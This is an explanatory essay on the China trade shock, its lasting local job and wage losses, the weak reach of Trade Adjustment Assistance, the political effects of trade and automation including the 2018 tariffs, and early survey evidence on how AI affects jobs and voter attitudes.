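China joined the World Trade Organization, which sets the rules for most international trade, in December 2001. American tariffs on Chinese goods barely changed. The United States already charged China the low rates it gave most other countries, but Congress could withdraw those rates in any year. If it had, the average tariff would have risen from about 4 percent to about 37 percent. In 2000 Congress voted to make the low rates permanent once China joined. American companies could then move production to China without worrying that a vote in Congress would ruin the investment.

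President Bill Clinton presented the deal as one-way, with China opening its markets and the United States only maintaining the access it already gave. Most economists expected the losses to be small and thinly spread. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) explains the usual view that workers would move. If furniture factories closed around Hickory, North Carolina, the workers would change jobs or move to other cities, and the closures would slightly lower the pay of less-educated workers everywhere without hurting Hickory more than other places.

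American imports from China grew from $26 billion in 1991 to $330 billion in 2007, after adjusting for inflation, while exports to China grew only from about $10 billion to $57 billion. The share of American spending that went to Chinese goods rose from 0.6 to 4.6 percent, rising fastest after 2001. Over the same years, the share of working-age Americans with manufacturing jobs fell from 12.6 to 8.4 percent.

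### Comparing places by their exposure

Manufacturing had been shrinking before China's exports took off, so the two trends alone do not show that imports cost jobs. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*, looked instead at differences between places. They divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties where most people both live and work. For each industry, they took the growth in imports from China and shared it among the zones in proportion to their share of that industry's workers. They then added up the industries and divided by the number of workers in the zone:

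exposure = Σ (zone's share of the industry's workers × growth in the industry's imports from China) / all workers in the zone

Suppose imports of Chinese furniture grow by $10 billion and the country has 500,000 furniture workers. A zone with 5,000 of them has 1 percent of the industry's workers, so its share of the import growth is $100 million. If the zone has 100,000 workers in all, its exposure is $1,000 per worker. A zone of the same size with only 500 furniture workers has an exposure of $100 per worker.

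This measure has a weakness, because imports can grow for reasons that have nothing to do with China. When Americans buy more houses, they want more furniture, so imports and American factory jobs rise together, which hides some of the damage from competition. To isolate the Chinese cause, Autor and colleagues used imports from China into eight other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia. If Chinese furniture sales surge in all of them at once, Chinese factories have probably become cheaper or better. The researchers counted only the part of American exposure that the other countries' imports could predict. This made the estimated effect on manufacturing jobs more than three times as large as in a simple comparison of zones.

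Other explanations are still possible. All the rich countries could have bought more of the same products at the same time, though that would make the researchers underestimate the harm. New machines could also have weakened the same industries everywhere and made room for Chinese imports. To check, the researchers tested whether zones that later faced Chinese competition were already losing manufacturing jobs faster in the 1970s and 1980s. They found no such pattern over the two decades combined.

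### How many jobs the imports cost

According to the 2013 estimates, if exposure rises by $1,000 per worker over ten years in a zone with 100,000 people of working age, about 600 fewer of them will have manufacturing jobs. About 180 fewer will have other jobs, though this estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero. About 220 more will be unemployed, and 550 more will neither have a job nor be looking for one. Between 2000 and 2007, exposure in the typical zone grew at about twice this rate.

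People without any college education were hit hardest. Their employment rate fell by 1.1 percentage points for each $1,000 of exposure, compared with 0.4 points for people who had been to college. Wages fell outside manufacturing too, probably because former factory workers competed for jobs in shops and on building sites while local people had less to spend. The researchers found no clear sign that people moved away, so the losses stayed local. The effects of AI may be less local, since Autor expects it to affect particular tasks across many regions, though the economist Torsten Slok thinks it will follow the same pattern (Rogelberg 2026, *‘The gains will be substantial’*).

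National totals vary with what researchers count. If every dollar of import growth did the same harm, Chinese imports would explain 44 percent of the fall in manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007. Autor and colleagues preferred to count only the import growth they could trace to changes in China, about half of the total, which gave 21 percent, or 1.53 million jobs. *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2016) included losses at suppliers and local businesses, and estimated that 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs were lost between 1999 and 2011. The figures that journalists usually repeat, 1 million manufacturing jobs and 2.4 million in all, appear in MIT's *Q&A* with Autor. They are not an update of the 1.53 million, because the years and methods differ.

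### Towns recovered but their workers mostly didn't

Growth in China's share of the American market slowed in about 2010, but Autor and colleagues found in 2021 that the damage had not faded by 2019. Exposed zones still had fewer manufacturing jobs, lower employment rates and lower incomes than other zones. The effects were worse where few people had degrees and where the local economy depended on a narrow range of industries. Only native-born people aged 25 to 39 and immigrants had left in noticeable numbers.

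For Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Places versus people*, the next step was to follow individual workers through tax and census records from 2000 to 2019. They found that exposed zones had more than regained the jobs they lost, mostly after 2014. The table compares a zone with another whose exposure was one standard deviation lower, which is a typical gap between zones:

| Effect of greater exposure | By 2010 | By 2019 |
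|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs, per 100 working-age residents in 2000 | −0.84 | −1.38 |
| Other jobs, per 100 working-age residents in 2000 | +0.52 | +3.49 |
| All jobs, per 100 working-age residents in 2000 | −0.32 | +2.11 |
| Share of working-age people in work, percentage points | −1.36 | −0.98 |

The last two rows are consistent because a place can gain jobs while a smaller share of its people work. If a town has 1,000 adults and 700 jobs, 70 percent of its adults are in work. If it grows to 1,100 adults and 748 jobs, that share drops to 68 percent. Exposed zones grew faster in population than other zones, partly because low-paid workers there became less likely to leave.

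The new jobs went mostly to people other than the factory workers. Many went to young adults who had been children in 2000 and to immigrants getting their first American job. Hispanic workers, women and graduates gained most. Nearly all the extra jobs were in relatively low-paying industries, such as restaurants, shops, schools and local health care. Autor and colleagues suggest that the aging factory workers may have created some of the demand for these services, since they brought Social Security and Medicare money into the area when they retired.

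People who had worked in manufacturing in 2000 did less well. By 2010, greater exposure had lowered their employment rate by almost one percentage point, and most of that gap had closed by 2019. But many had moved into worse-paid work nearby, and those who had started in the lower two-thirds of earners were less likely to reach the top third. They were also less likely than similar workers elsewhere to have found a job in another zone. Judged only by its number of jobs in 2019, an exposed town would have seemed to have adjusted well.

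### What the critics dispute

Most criticism of these studies concerns their estimates of total US job losses. Comparing places shows how much worse one did than another, but not what would have happened to either without Chinese imports. Suppose a furniture town ends up 500 jobs behind a similar town with no furniture factories. It may have lost 500 jobs while the other town stayed the same, or it may have lost 300 while the other gained 200 because cheap imports helped its shops and builders. The gap is 500 either way, but the two towns together lose 500 jobs in the first case and 100 in the second.

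*You Autor Know*, from AEI, a free-market think tank in Washington, makes this objection and blames the economists for encouraging people to misread their work. Bertrand (2021), commenting on the persistence paper, also questioned how much of the national fall in manufacturing the China shock could explain. She added that this did not change the finding that extreme exposure may have harmed some communities for a long time.

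Counting exports also reduces the estimated job losses. When Autor and colleagues (2013) subtracted exports to China from imports, the estimated effect on manufacturing jobs fell by about a quarter. Feenstra, Ma and Xu (2019), in *US Exports and Employment*, counted exports to the whole world and found that they offset most of the jobs lost to China. But much of that export growth would have happened whether or not China joined the World Trade Organization, so their result better reflects the effect of trade as a whole than that of the China shock. Bloom, Handley and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Chinese Trade on U.S. Employment*, found that areas with many graduates gained service jobs as manufacturing shrank. They argue that trade with China moved jobs from the interior to the coasts and had little effect on the total number of jobs.

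Cheap imports also made everyone's money go further. Economic models that include this benefit find that the China shock made the United States as a whole richer, though only by about 0.2 percent or less. Jaravel and Sager, who estimated the effect on prices directly, found that consumer prices fell by much more, an estimated 1.25 percent for the import growth of a typical decade between 2000 and 2012. Autor and colleagues set gains of different sizes against the income losses they had measured in each zone, and counted the zones that still came out behind:

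| Assumed national gain in real income | Zones left poorer | Share of population living there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22% | 223 | 32.8% |
| 0.44% | 173 | 15.9% |
| 1.25% | 82 | 6.3% |

Even by a generous estimate of the benefits, about one American in sixteen lived in a zone that lost out, and the people who lost were probably a smaller group within those zones. These arguments about prices, exports and totals don't show that the exposed towns kept their jobs. Hanson himself said, when *On the Persistence of the China Shock* came out, that nothing in it challenged the idea that free trade raises national income.

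Adão, Kolesár and Morales (2019) pointed out in *Shift-Share Designs* that standard methods exaggerate the precision of the local estimates. These methods treat zones as independent, but two distant zones can share the same industries and so suffer the same unmeasured shocks. Correcting for this widened the margins of error substantially, though the effect on manufacturing jobs held up. The local losses are therefore much better established than any national total, and they are also the losses that voters in those towns could see.

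### How exposed places voted

In the early years of the shock, voters punished whoever was president. *Costly Jobs* (Margalit 2011) compared records of workers who had applied for federal help after losing jobs to foreign competition with changes in the president's share of the vote in each area. Voters reacted substantially more strongly to these losses than to losses from other causes, especially when a company had moved the work abroad. Like Rodrik's example of Harry and John, this suggests that people care how a job was lost as well as whether it was lost.

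Feigenbaum and Hall (2015), in *How Legislators Respond to Localized Economic Shocks*, found that representatives from districts exposed to Chinese imports began to vote for more protection on trade bills, but did not change how they voted on other issues. Up to 2010, exposure did not affect whether incumbents won re-election or which party held the seat. Representatives could apparently protect their seats by opposing trade deals that passed anyway.

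The more lasting change was a move to the right. *Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Majlesi, 2020) applied the exposure measure to elections from 2000 to 2016, again using other rich countries' imports from China to isolate the effect of China's growing exports. People in more exposed areas watched more Fox News, a conservative channel, and those areas became more likely to elect Republicans to Congress. Majority-white counties moved toward conservative Republicans, while counties where minorities were the majority moved toward liberal Democrats. Moderate Democrats lost ground in both. Autor and his colleagues describe the evidence as strong but not definitive.

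They also estimated that if Chinese imports had grown half as much, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and with them the 2016 presidential election. Donald Trump won each of those states by less than one percentage point, so a small effect was enough to change the result. Almost anything else that moved a small share of the vote in those states could be said to have decided the election in the same way. But the estimate does show that a loss affecting few people can matter a great deal when those people live in closely divided states.

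Western Europe had a similar experience. Colantone and Stanig (2018), in *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism*, studied elections in 15 countries between 1988 and 2007. They estimated each region's exposure to Chinese imports from its earlier mix of industries, and used American imports from China to isolate the import growth that originated in China. In regions one standard deviation more exposed, radical-right parties gained about 1.7 percentage points, compared with an average vote share of around 5 percent. People in exposed regions moved to the right even if their own jobs were safe, so counting only the unemployed would underestimate the political reaction.

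These results don't fit Rodrik's partial rule that trade shocks help the populist left. One reason may be that parties on the right offered to restrict both trade and immigration. In the exposed American zones, older white men without degrees lost factory jobs at the same time as newcomers, many of them immigrants or the children of immigrants, filled new jobs. The newcomers rarely took the older men's jobs, but people could easily have linked the job losses to the newcomers.

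The Republican gains of 2016 cannot have been only another vote against the party in the White House, which was then Democratic, because the areas that gained tariff protection moved further toward Trump in 2020, when he was the incumbent.

### Trade Adjustment Assistance

Since 1962, the United States has had a program, Trade Adjustment Assistance, for workers who lose their jobs to trade. A group of workers, their union or their employer petitions the Department of Labor, which investigates whether imports or moving work abroad contributed to the layoffs. Certified workers can get retraining, income support while they train, and help paying for a job search. Workers who lose their jobs to automation generally don't qualify, nor do those at local businesses, such as diners, that close because a factory did.

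Very little of this money reached the places that needed it. Autor and colleagues estimated what an extra $1,000 of exposure per worker did to government payments and earnings in a zone:

| Change per year for each $1,000 of exposure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Wage income, per working-age adult | −$549 |
| All government payments to individuals, per resident | +$58 |
| Federal disability insurance, per resident | +$8.40 |
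| Trade Adjustment Assistance, per resident | +$0.23 |

Disability insurance thus provided more than thirty times as much support as the program designed for the purpose. About one in ten people who lost work ended up on it. Like the Polish disability pensions, it supported people only if they did little or no work, and most recipients stay on it until they retire or die. No one in Washington seems to have planned it as compensation for trade, and voters had no reason to see it that way.

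Workers who did get Trade Adjustment Assistance may have benefited, despite the poor results in the 2012 evaluation that Rodrik cites. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, used a better comparison. Some government investigators approve more petitions than others, so whether a borderline group of workers got help depended partly on who handled its case. Workers whose petitions succeeded earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years, although the yearly advantage had disappeared by the end of that period.

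The program may also have softened the political reaction. Margalit found that between 2000 and 2004, the president lost fewer votes over trade-related layoffs in areas where the government had certified more of the affected workers. This is a correlation, and areas that got more workers certified, perhaps because they had active unions, may have differed in other ways. If the effect is real, it was too small to matter nationally because the program reached so few people. In July 2022 Congress let the program's authority to accept new workers lapse.

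### The 2018 tariffs helped the party more than the workers

In 2018 and 2019 the Trump administration raised the average American tariff on Chinese goods from 3.1 to 21.0 percent, and China raised its tariffs on American goods from 8.0 to 21.8 percent. *Help for the Heartland* (Autor, Beck and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the new tariffs protected each commuting zone's industries and how much foreign retaliation hurt them. It tracks jobs through the end of 2023 and votes through 2024.

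The American tariffs brought almost no gains to the places they protected. At average exposure, they raised the employment rate by 0.07 percentage points, which is too little to distinguish from zero, and they didn't raise workers' earnings. Protected firms sold more, but at least half of the increase came from higher prices, and the firms spent more of the gains on machinery than on new workers. Retaliation reduced employment at first, especially in farming, but the effect faded.

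The political effect was larger. The researchers estimate that the American tariffs raised Trump's share of the two-party vote in the 2020 and 2024 elections by 0.81 points in areas with average exposure, while retaliation barely reduced it. The combined effect of tariffs and farm subsidies was 1.07 points in zones that the China shock had hit hard, compared with 0.46 points elsewhere. *Help for the Heartland* (Autor, Beck and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, also found that protected areas became more likely to elect Republicans to Congress.

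Some of this could reflect an existing trend, since the industrial Midwest was moving toward Republicans before the tariffs. Controlling for each zone's swing between 2012 and 2016 reduced the estimate only modestly, but that adjustment may not fully account for the trend, and the margin of error is wide. Other economists found, however, that retaliation against the tariffs cost Republicans seats in the 2018 midterm elections.

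People in areas protected by the tariffs do not seem to have been misled about their economic effects. They were no more likely than others to report that their household income had risen. In a national poll in August 2019, 80 percent of Republican voters supported the tariffs, but 60 percent also agreed that American consumers were paying for them. Autor and colleagues conclude that voters were rewarding Trump for confronting China. If they are right, a government can win back support by acting against whatever people blame for their losses, even if this doesn't make them better off.

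The government also compensated farmers, paying them more than $23 billion between late 2018 and early 2020 for losses from retaliatory tariffs. That was nearly forty times the 2007 cost of Trade Adjustment Assistance (roughly $600 million, or about $2 per American). The payments created some jobs, and Trump gained votes in the zones that received more money. Compensation seems to have worked politically here, where it was large and quick and obviously came from the government that had caused the loss. It also went to a well-organized group that already supported the governing party, advantages that the furniture workers of the early 2000s lacked.

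### The delay before policy changed

The first large tariffs on Chinese goods came more than sixteen years after China joined the World Trade Organization, and about eight years after its share of the American market had leveled off. Several things probably delayed the reaction. Until 2007, the housing boom gave construction work to many men without degrees, which hid part of the decline in manufacturing (Charles, Hurst and Notowidigdo, 2016, *The Masking of the Decline in Manufacturing Employment by the Housing Bubble*). Economists and officials also kept believing that American workers were adjusting well for nearly two decades after the export boom began.

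Before 2016, voters had little choice on trade. Presidents of both parties signed trade agreements, and opponents of trade within each party lost the argument. New Zealanders had the same problem in 1990, when the only party that could replace Labour also wanted to liberalize. In 2016, voters exposed to Chinese competition could choose Trump, a major-party candidate who promised to reverse the policy, and Bernie Sanders ran a strong campaign for the Democratic nomination on a similar promise. Most Americans had still not turned against trade. The change came from a minority with a strong grievance in pivotal states and a candidate willing to campaign on it.

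Joe Biden's administration kept nearly all the tariffs and in 2024 raised some, including the one on Chinese electric cars, which went to 100 percent. After returning to office in 2025, Trump used a law meant for national emergencies to impose tariffs on most countries and raise those on Chinese goods by as much as 145 percentage points. A truce in May 2025 reversed most of the increase on Chinese goods. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law did not authorize tariffs. The ruling left the tariffs of 2018 and 2019 in place because they rest on a separate trade law. Trump then turned to other laws, beginning with a general tariff that could last only 150 days without a vote in Congress.

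New Zealand, Poland and Russia kept most of their market reforms after voters turned on the reformers. In the United States, the backlash led to restrictions on trade itself, but they came too late to protect the people who had lost most. A furniture worker who was 45 when China joined the World Trade Organization was past 60 when the tariffs began. By then, the towns that had lost factories were already adding jobs in restaurants and clinics.

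## How voters react to automation, from industrial robots to AI

Machines have probably cost American factory workers more jobs than Chinese imports, yet the backlash of 2016 led to tariffs on China but not to limits on robots. If people who lose work to AI react the same way, they may bring down governments and disrupt trade without slowing AI. Robots have been in factories long enough for researchers to measure how they affected votes, and newer experiments test how people respond to AI.

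Textile workers in Lancashire rioted against machines in 1779, and the Luddites smashed machinery between 1811 and 1813. Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, attribute this anger to how the gains from mechanization were shared. Between 1780 and 1840, British output per worker rose by 46 percent but real wages by only 14 percent, and hand-loom weavers' incomes fell to bare subsistence. Most workers couldn't vote, and the government acted firmly against anyone who tried to stop the machines. American telephone operators and dockworkers also lost their jobs to machines in the twentieth century, but by then most workers could move into better-paid jobs and had less reason to resist.

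### Robots and radical-right voting in western Europe

An industrial robot is a reprogrammable machine that can weld, assemble or pack goods without an operator. The economists Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that each additional robot in an American commuting zone reduced employment there by about six jobs, with the largest losses among people without a college education.

Researchers who want to know how such losses affect votes can't simply compare people in automated jobs with everyone else, because the people whom robots replaced now do other work or none. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, got round this by asking what job each person would probably have had before robots spread. They studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015 and predicted each person's likely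 job from age, sex, education and region. Their measure of exposure works roughly like this:

exposure = Σ (chance of having held each job × how easily machines can do that job) × pace of robot adoption in the country

Suppose a man without a degree in a car-making region would once have had a 40 percent chance of working on an assembly line, which scores 0.9 for ease of automation, and a 60 percent chance of other work, which scores 0.2. Weighting each score by its probability gives him 0.48. A woman with a degree there might have had only a 5 percent chance of working on the line, which gives her about 0.24. If the country adopts robots twice as fast, both scores double, and so does the gap between them. The measure also includes people whom layoff figures leave out, such as a young man who would once have got a job in the car plant and now delivers parcels. He has never lost a job to a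 robot but is still worse off because of them.

Three Bocconi University researchers found that voters at the 75th percentile of exposure to automation were 3.5 percentage points more likely to support a radical-right party than voters at the 25th. That gap is large relative to these parties' average support in the sample, which was only about 5 percent. In northern France in 2002, the difference between the most and least exposed people reached 6.5 points.

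The result held after the researchers controlled for hostility to immigrants, traditional values, fear of losing status, and globalization. But the measure depends on age, sex and education, which help predict radical-right voting regardless of automation, so the effect of robots is hard to separate from the effects of those traits. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *We Were the Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019), avoids this problem by comparing election results across districts in 14 countries. It estimates each district's exposure from its earlier mix of industries and uses robot adoption in other countries to screen out local causes. Nationalist and radical-right parties gained in the more exposed districts too. The two methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement makes the finding more credible.

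Left-wing parties gained nothing, and the mainstream left may have lost votes. This is surprising, because workers whose jobs are at risk from automation say they want the government to do more about inequality. Anelli and colleagues suggest that social democratic parties had moved toward the center on economic policy, that the unions linking them to factory workers had weakened, and that after the financial crisis voters doubted governments could afford to compensate them. The radical right offered a broad promise to take back control from impersonal global forces. To protect workers, it sometimes proposed taxing companies that adopted robots, but it relied much more on opposition to immigration and nostalgia for an older way of life.

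### Did robots elect Donald Trump?

Frey and colleagues estimated how much robot use grew in each of 722 US commuting zones between 2011 and 2015, based on the industries where local people worked. They compared this with the change in the Republican share of the vote in 3,108 counties between 2012 and 2016. The Republican share rose by 1.3 percentage points more in a county at the 75th percentile of estimated robot growth than in one at the 25th.

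That simple comparison exaggerates the effect of robots, because the exposed counties also had fewer graduates and more factories. Comparing counties within the same state and allowing for differences in population, industry and Chinese imports reduces the gap to about 0.4 points. The researchers' preferred estimate is about 0.9 points, based on each area's mix of industries in 1980, which recent local events could not have influenced. The average county moved 5.9 points toward the Republicans in that election.

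Frey and colleagues then recalculated the 2016 result as if robot exposure had grown more slowly. The table gives Trump's lead over Clinton in percentage points, so a minus sign means that Clinton wins the state:

| Growth in robot exposure | Michigan | Wisconsin | Pennsylvania | Trump's electoral votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 306 |
| 10% lower | −0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 290 |
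| 75% lower | −2.92 | −0.05 | 0.15 | 280 |
| 95% lower | −3.75 | −0.26 | −0.01 | 260 |

Under the larger estimate, Clinton would have won the 270 electoral votes she needed only if robot use had hardly grown, and even then only by carrying Pennsylvania by 0.01 points, or roughly 600 of six million votes. Under the smaller estimate, which compares counties within states, only Michigan of the three states would have switched to Clinton. Robots probably helped Trump, but these numbers are too fragile to show that he won because of them.

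Trump barely mentioned technology during the campaign. He promised to bring back mining and manufacturing jobs that machines had long since taken over. Frey and colleagues point out that this implied a promise to restrict automation, though few voters would have noticed.

### Why welfare spending has not softened the reaction

Many of the people whom automation pushes toward the populist right still have their jobs. Brookings' *Does automation increase support for the far right* describes a study by Kurer (2020) of workers in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Workers who had kept their routine jobs were more likely to vote for the populist right. Those who had lost or left such jobs tended to support left-wing parties, but were 6 to 15 percent more likely to abstain.

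American turnout figures also suggest that some people respond to automation by withdrawing from politics. By one estimate, the growth in robots over eight years reduced turnout in presidential elections by about a million votes, whereas Chinese imports had no effect. Some East Germans who lost their jobs in the early 1990s also withdrew. People who stop voting can't punish politicians for their losses, so a technology can do a lot of harm before it shows up in election results.

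Gingrich (2019), in *Did State Responses to Automation Matter for Voters?*, tested whether compensation changed how workers exposed to automation voted. She pooled 20 waves of an international survey and compared countries that had responded to the loss of industrial jobs with different policies, such as early retirement benefits, more public services or stricter rules on hiring and firing. Exposed workers were more likely to vote for the mainstream left, and also more likely to vote for right-wing populists. The amount of compensation made little difference, and where it did, it increased both kinds of voting.

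Gingrich's findings conflict with those of Anelli and colleagues on the mainstream left but agree with them on right-wing populists. The studies cover different countries and measure exposure differently, so both could be right about their own samples. *Did state responses to automation matter for voters?*, a summary from the British research institute IFOW, attributes the move to the left in Gingrich's results to material losses and the move to the populist right to a loss of status.

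If Kurer is right, compensation may also have gone to the wrong people politically. A laid-off machinist can draw unemployment benefits but may not vote, while a former colleague who still has a job but worries about its value gets nothing from them and may vote for a populist. Welfare spending may still reduce the backlash, since Gingrich's comparison can't show how people would have voted in the same country with less of it. But governments should not expect unemployment benefits to win much consent from people who are still at work.

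### Blaming trade and immigrants for what machines did

In the United States, workers whose jobs were at higher risk of automation were more likely to want less immigration and to oppose free-trade agreements. One analysis of the 2016 American National Election Studies, a large survey of voters, matched 2,652 workers' descriptions of their jobs with estimates of how likely computers were to take over each occupation, on a scale from 0 to 1. Workers at the top of the scale had about 45 percent higher odds of giving a more restrictive answer on immigration than workers at the bottom, and about 35 percent higher odds on trade, after accounting for education, income, party, nationalism and feelings about other ethnic groups. Risk had no clear effect on views of offshoring, perhaps because 70 percent of all respondents already wanted the government to discourage it.

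The pattern also held among teachers, firefighters, waiters and others whose jobs imports can't replace, which suggests that workers were blaming the wrong cause. But some may have been right to blame trade, such as a waiter whose customers worked at a factory that closed because of imports.

People rarely brought up automation unless asked about it. When the 2016 survey asked people to name the country's most important problem, only three of 3,650 answers mentioned automation or technology. But when a 2014 poll asked Americans aged 25 to 54 why they were out of work, 35 percent cited technology replacing jobs as a reason, slightly more than the 32 percent who cited jobs going overseas. In 2017, 58 percent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that there should be limits on how many jobs businesses can replace with machines, even if the machines are better and cheaper, but no politician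 was campaigning for such limits.

Politicians had good reasons to talk about foreigners instead of automation. A tariff or a border wall is easy to explain and is aimed at people who can't vote. Arguing for limits on automation would mean telling voters that efficiency is bad for them, and most people like what technology does for them as consumers. Hillary Clinton was the only major candidate in 2016 to acknowledge automation as a problem, and her campaign website mentioned it six times.

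Correcting people's beliefs may not change this. Baobao Zhang ran three experiments that made people more aware of automation at work, but this did not reduce their opposition to globalization or increase their support for policies to prepare workers (*No rage against machines*, Berkman Klein Center, 2019). Automation may even make people more hostile to immigrants. In an experiment that Anelli and colleagues describe, participants chose which workers a company should lay off, and they picked more immigrants when the company was adopting labor-saving machines than when it was merely restructuring.

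### What AI had done to jobs by late 2026

Far fewer people had lost their jobs to AI by late 2026 than had lost them to industrial machinery over the previous decades, and the clearest losses were among people starting work. In a study whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford University found in August 2026 that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. In October the Banque de France, the French central bank, reported in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in the total number of workers.

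A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US suggests a larger effect. It estimates that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if the pre-pandemic trend had continued, according to Axios's *1m+ missing jobs*. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The report names AI only as a possible cause, and the size of the shortfall depends on the assumption that the earlier trend would have continued. The Stanford and French studies compare more exposed jobs with less exposed ones, so they are better evidence about AI in particular, but they would miss any effect AI has on the whole economy.

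In the French and American white-collar figures, the damage comes mainly from reduced hiring. Robots similarly left fewer manufacturing jobs for new entrants in Germany. The political effects of reduced hiring may be harder to predict than those of layoffs, because a graduate who sends 200 applications and hears nothing can't tell whether AI, high interest rates or her own résumé is to blame, and she has no laid-off colleagues to protest with. The miners of Bischofferode in East Germany, by contrast, knew who had closed their mine and could occupy it.

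### What experiments on AI have found

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy from October to early November 2024 for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. About two-thirds of respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and 64 percent wanted politicians to act on automation and AI. Only 24 percent knew that chatbots work by prediction rather than by fixed rules or by copying the human brain.

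The researchers then showed some participants a statement by a fictitious politician. An optimistic version promised new jobs and support for AI, a pessimistic one warned of job losses and promised to protect workers, and a balanced one combined the two. Afterwards participants could choose to sign one of three petitions on the website Change.org that matched the statements. The table shows how each statement changed the responses, in percentage points, compared with those of people who read nothing:

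| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | no clear effect |

The pessimistic statement made people more worried and more supportive of government action, but no more willing to sign anything. Each statement mostly persuaded people who had started with the opposite view, so opinions moved toward the middle. Battiston and colleagues conclude that parties have little to gain from campaigning on AI, which would explain why they had said so little about it.

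Several details weaken that conclusion. About 43 percent of participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3 percent did so on the website, so saying they would sign did not reliably predict signing. Of those who signed, 52 percent chose the balanced petition, 36 percent the pessimistic one and 12 percent the optimistic one. The statements also made opinions more polarized among people in the jobs most exposed to AI and among those neither working nor studying, the groups most likely to start a backlash. A single message from an unknown politician is also a weak test of a campaign. When the researchers went back to 2,991 of the participants about two months later, the effects on policy views had disappeared.

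People may react differently when the threat is to their own work. Battiston and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Anelli and co-authors, who showed workers videos of AI models doing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The videos increased support for policies that restrict the technology, such as AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. If this result holds outside a survey, people who see AI doing their work will want to limit it, and higher benefits will not satisfy them.

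Politicians may still find AI a less useful issue than foreign competition. According to Battiston and colleagues, Borwein and co-authors found that candidates who promise to protect workers gain less support when the threat is automation or AI than when it is offshoring or immigration. This fits the evidence that workers hurt by robots then voted against foreigners. Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, however, argue in *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization* that attitudes to the two issues have common foundations. They ran a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of a hypothetical scenario at once to find out which ones people care about. Both studies could be right if people weigh the benefits and harms of AI much as they weigh those of trade but get angrier when the winners are foreigners.

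People also care why jobs are cut. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) reports on a survey of 24,493 people in South Korea, the United States and nine European countries. Respondents were most likely to want strict rules on AI at work when they read that it would eliminate jobs without making firms more profitable. Demand for strict rules fell sharply when they read that AI would also create jobs. Left-leaning people wanted stricter rules than right-leaning people, but the effect on jobs changed opinions across the political spectrum, and radical-right voters were as sensitive to it as anyone else.

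Majorities in all 11 countries also wanted an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, from around 60 percent in Italy and South Korea to more than 80 percent in the United Kingdom. Support for a regulator is a weak sign of backlash, because people who want AI to go ahead safely can favor one too. The findings about jobs are more useful because they suggest that public consent depends on how AI affects employment. Most people neither supported nor opposed AI unconditionally.

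Battiston and colleagues ran their survey before the 2024 American election, and Sacchi and Buzzelli describe theirs as a baseline from before the recent debate about slowing AI down. Neither survey can show how voters respond now that candidates campaign on AI. The pessimism has lasted, though, and Lippert (2026) describes a survey of 37 countries in which more people expected AI to cause job loss than growth.

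### What a guaranteed income would not replace

Most proposals to compensate people for losing work to AI involve money, but people also value their jobs for other reasons. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, asked 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India how much guaranteed income they would need to give up their jobs. Most would leave for an income equal to their current salary, but one in five would stay even if offered 120 percent of it. Google DeepMind, which develops AI, supported the survey, and Jacobs is affiliated with the company and the University of Oxford.

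The refusals were not confined to people with well-paid or interesting jobs:

| Group | Would stay even at 120% of salary |
|---|---|
| Low income | 21% |
| Middle income | 18% |
| High income | 22% |
| White-collar | 21% |
| Blue-collar | 17% |

Jacobs sorted workers by what they mainly got from their jobs. A third valued the work for its own sake, 23 percent the company of other people and 17 percent status, while 26 percent worked mainly for the money. Those who valued the work itself were the most likely to refuse any offer. Those who worked for status would accept the least, typically 60 percent of their salary, and most of them would have started a business or looked for another job. That might not be possible if AI had taken those jobs too.

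Survey respondents could refuse the offer, but workers replaced by AI would have no choice. Some of those who accepted might resent being pushed out on the same terms. But people often overstate what they would refuse in a hypothetical question, and some respondents may have doubted that anyone would keep paying them for life. Workers who thought AI was likely to automate their jobs asked for less, perhaps because they expected to lose the jobs anyway. Still, even if a government replaced every lost salary in full, at least a fifth of workers would probably feel worse off. No country in this history, including Germany after reunification, has tried a policy that generous.

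Jacobs also found that, in general, people who worked for money had the gloomiest view of AI's political effects and were the most in favor of redistribution. But among workers who expected AI to harm jobs in their own industry, political pessimism and the belief that the system is rigged rose most among those who valued work for other reasons. These workers can't be won over with a payment as easily as people who work mainly for money. This may help explain why Gingrich found that welfare spending did so little to reduce populist voting, though Jacobs's survey measures attitudes at one moment and can't show what caused them.

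### Which parts of the argument hold up

The argument about public consent depends on the losses from AI being concentrated. By late 2026 there was some evidence that they were, but mainly among people in their early twenties, who are spread across many towns and vote less than older people. The losses were also slower than in East Germany. Faster layoffs of experienced workers would probably change the politics more than a further drop in entry-level hiring would.

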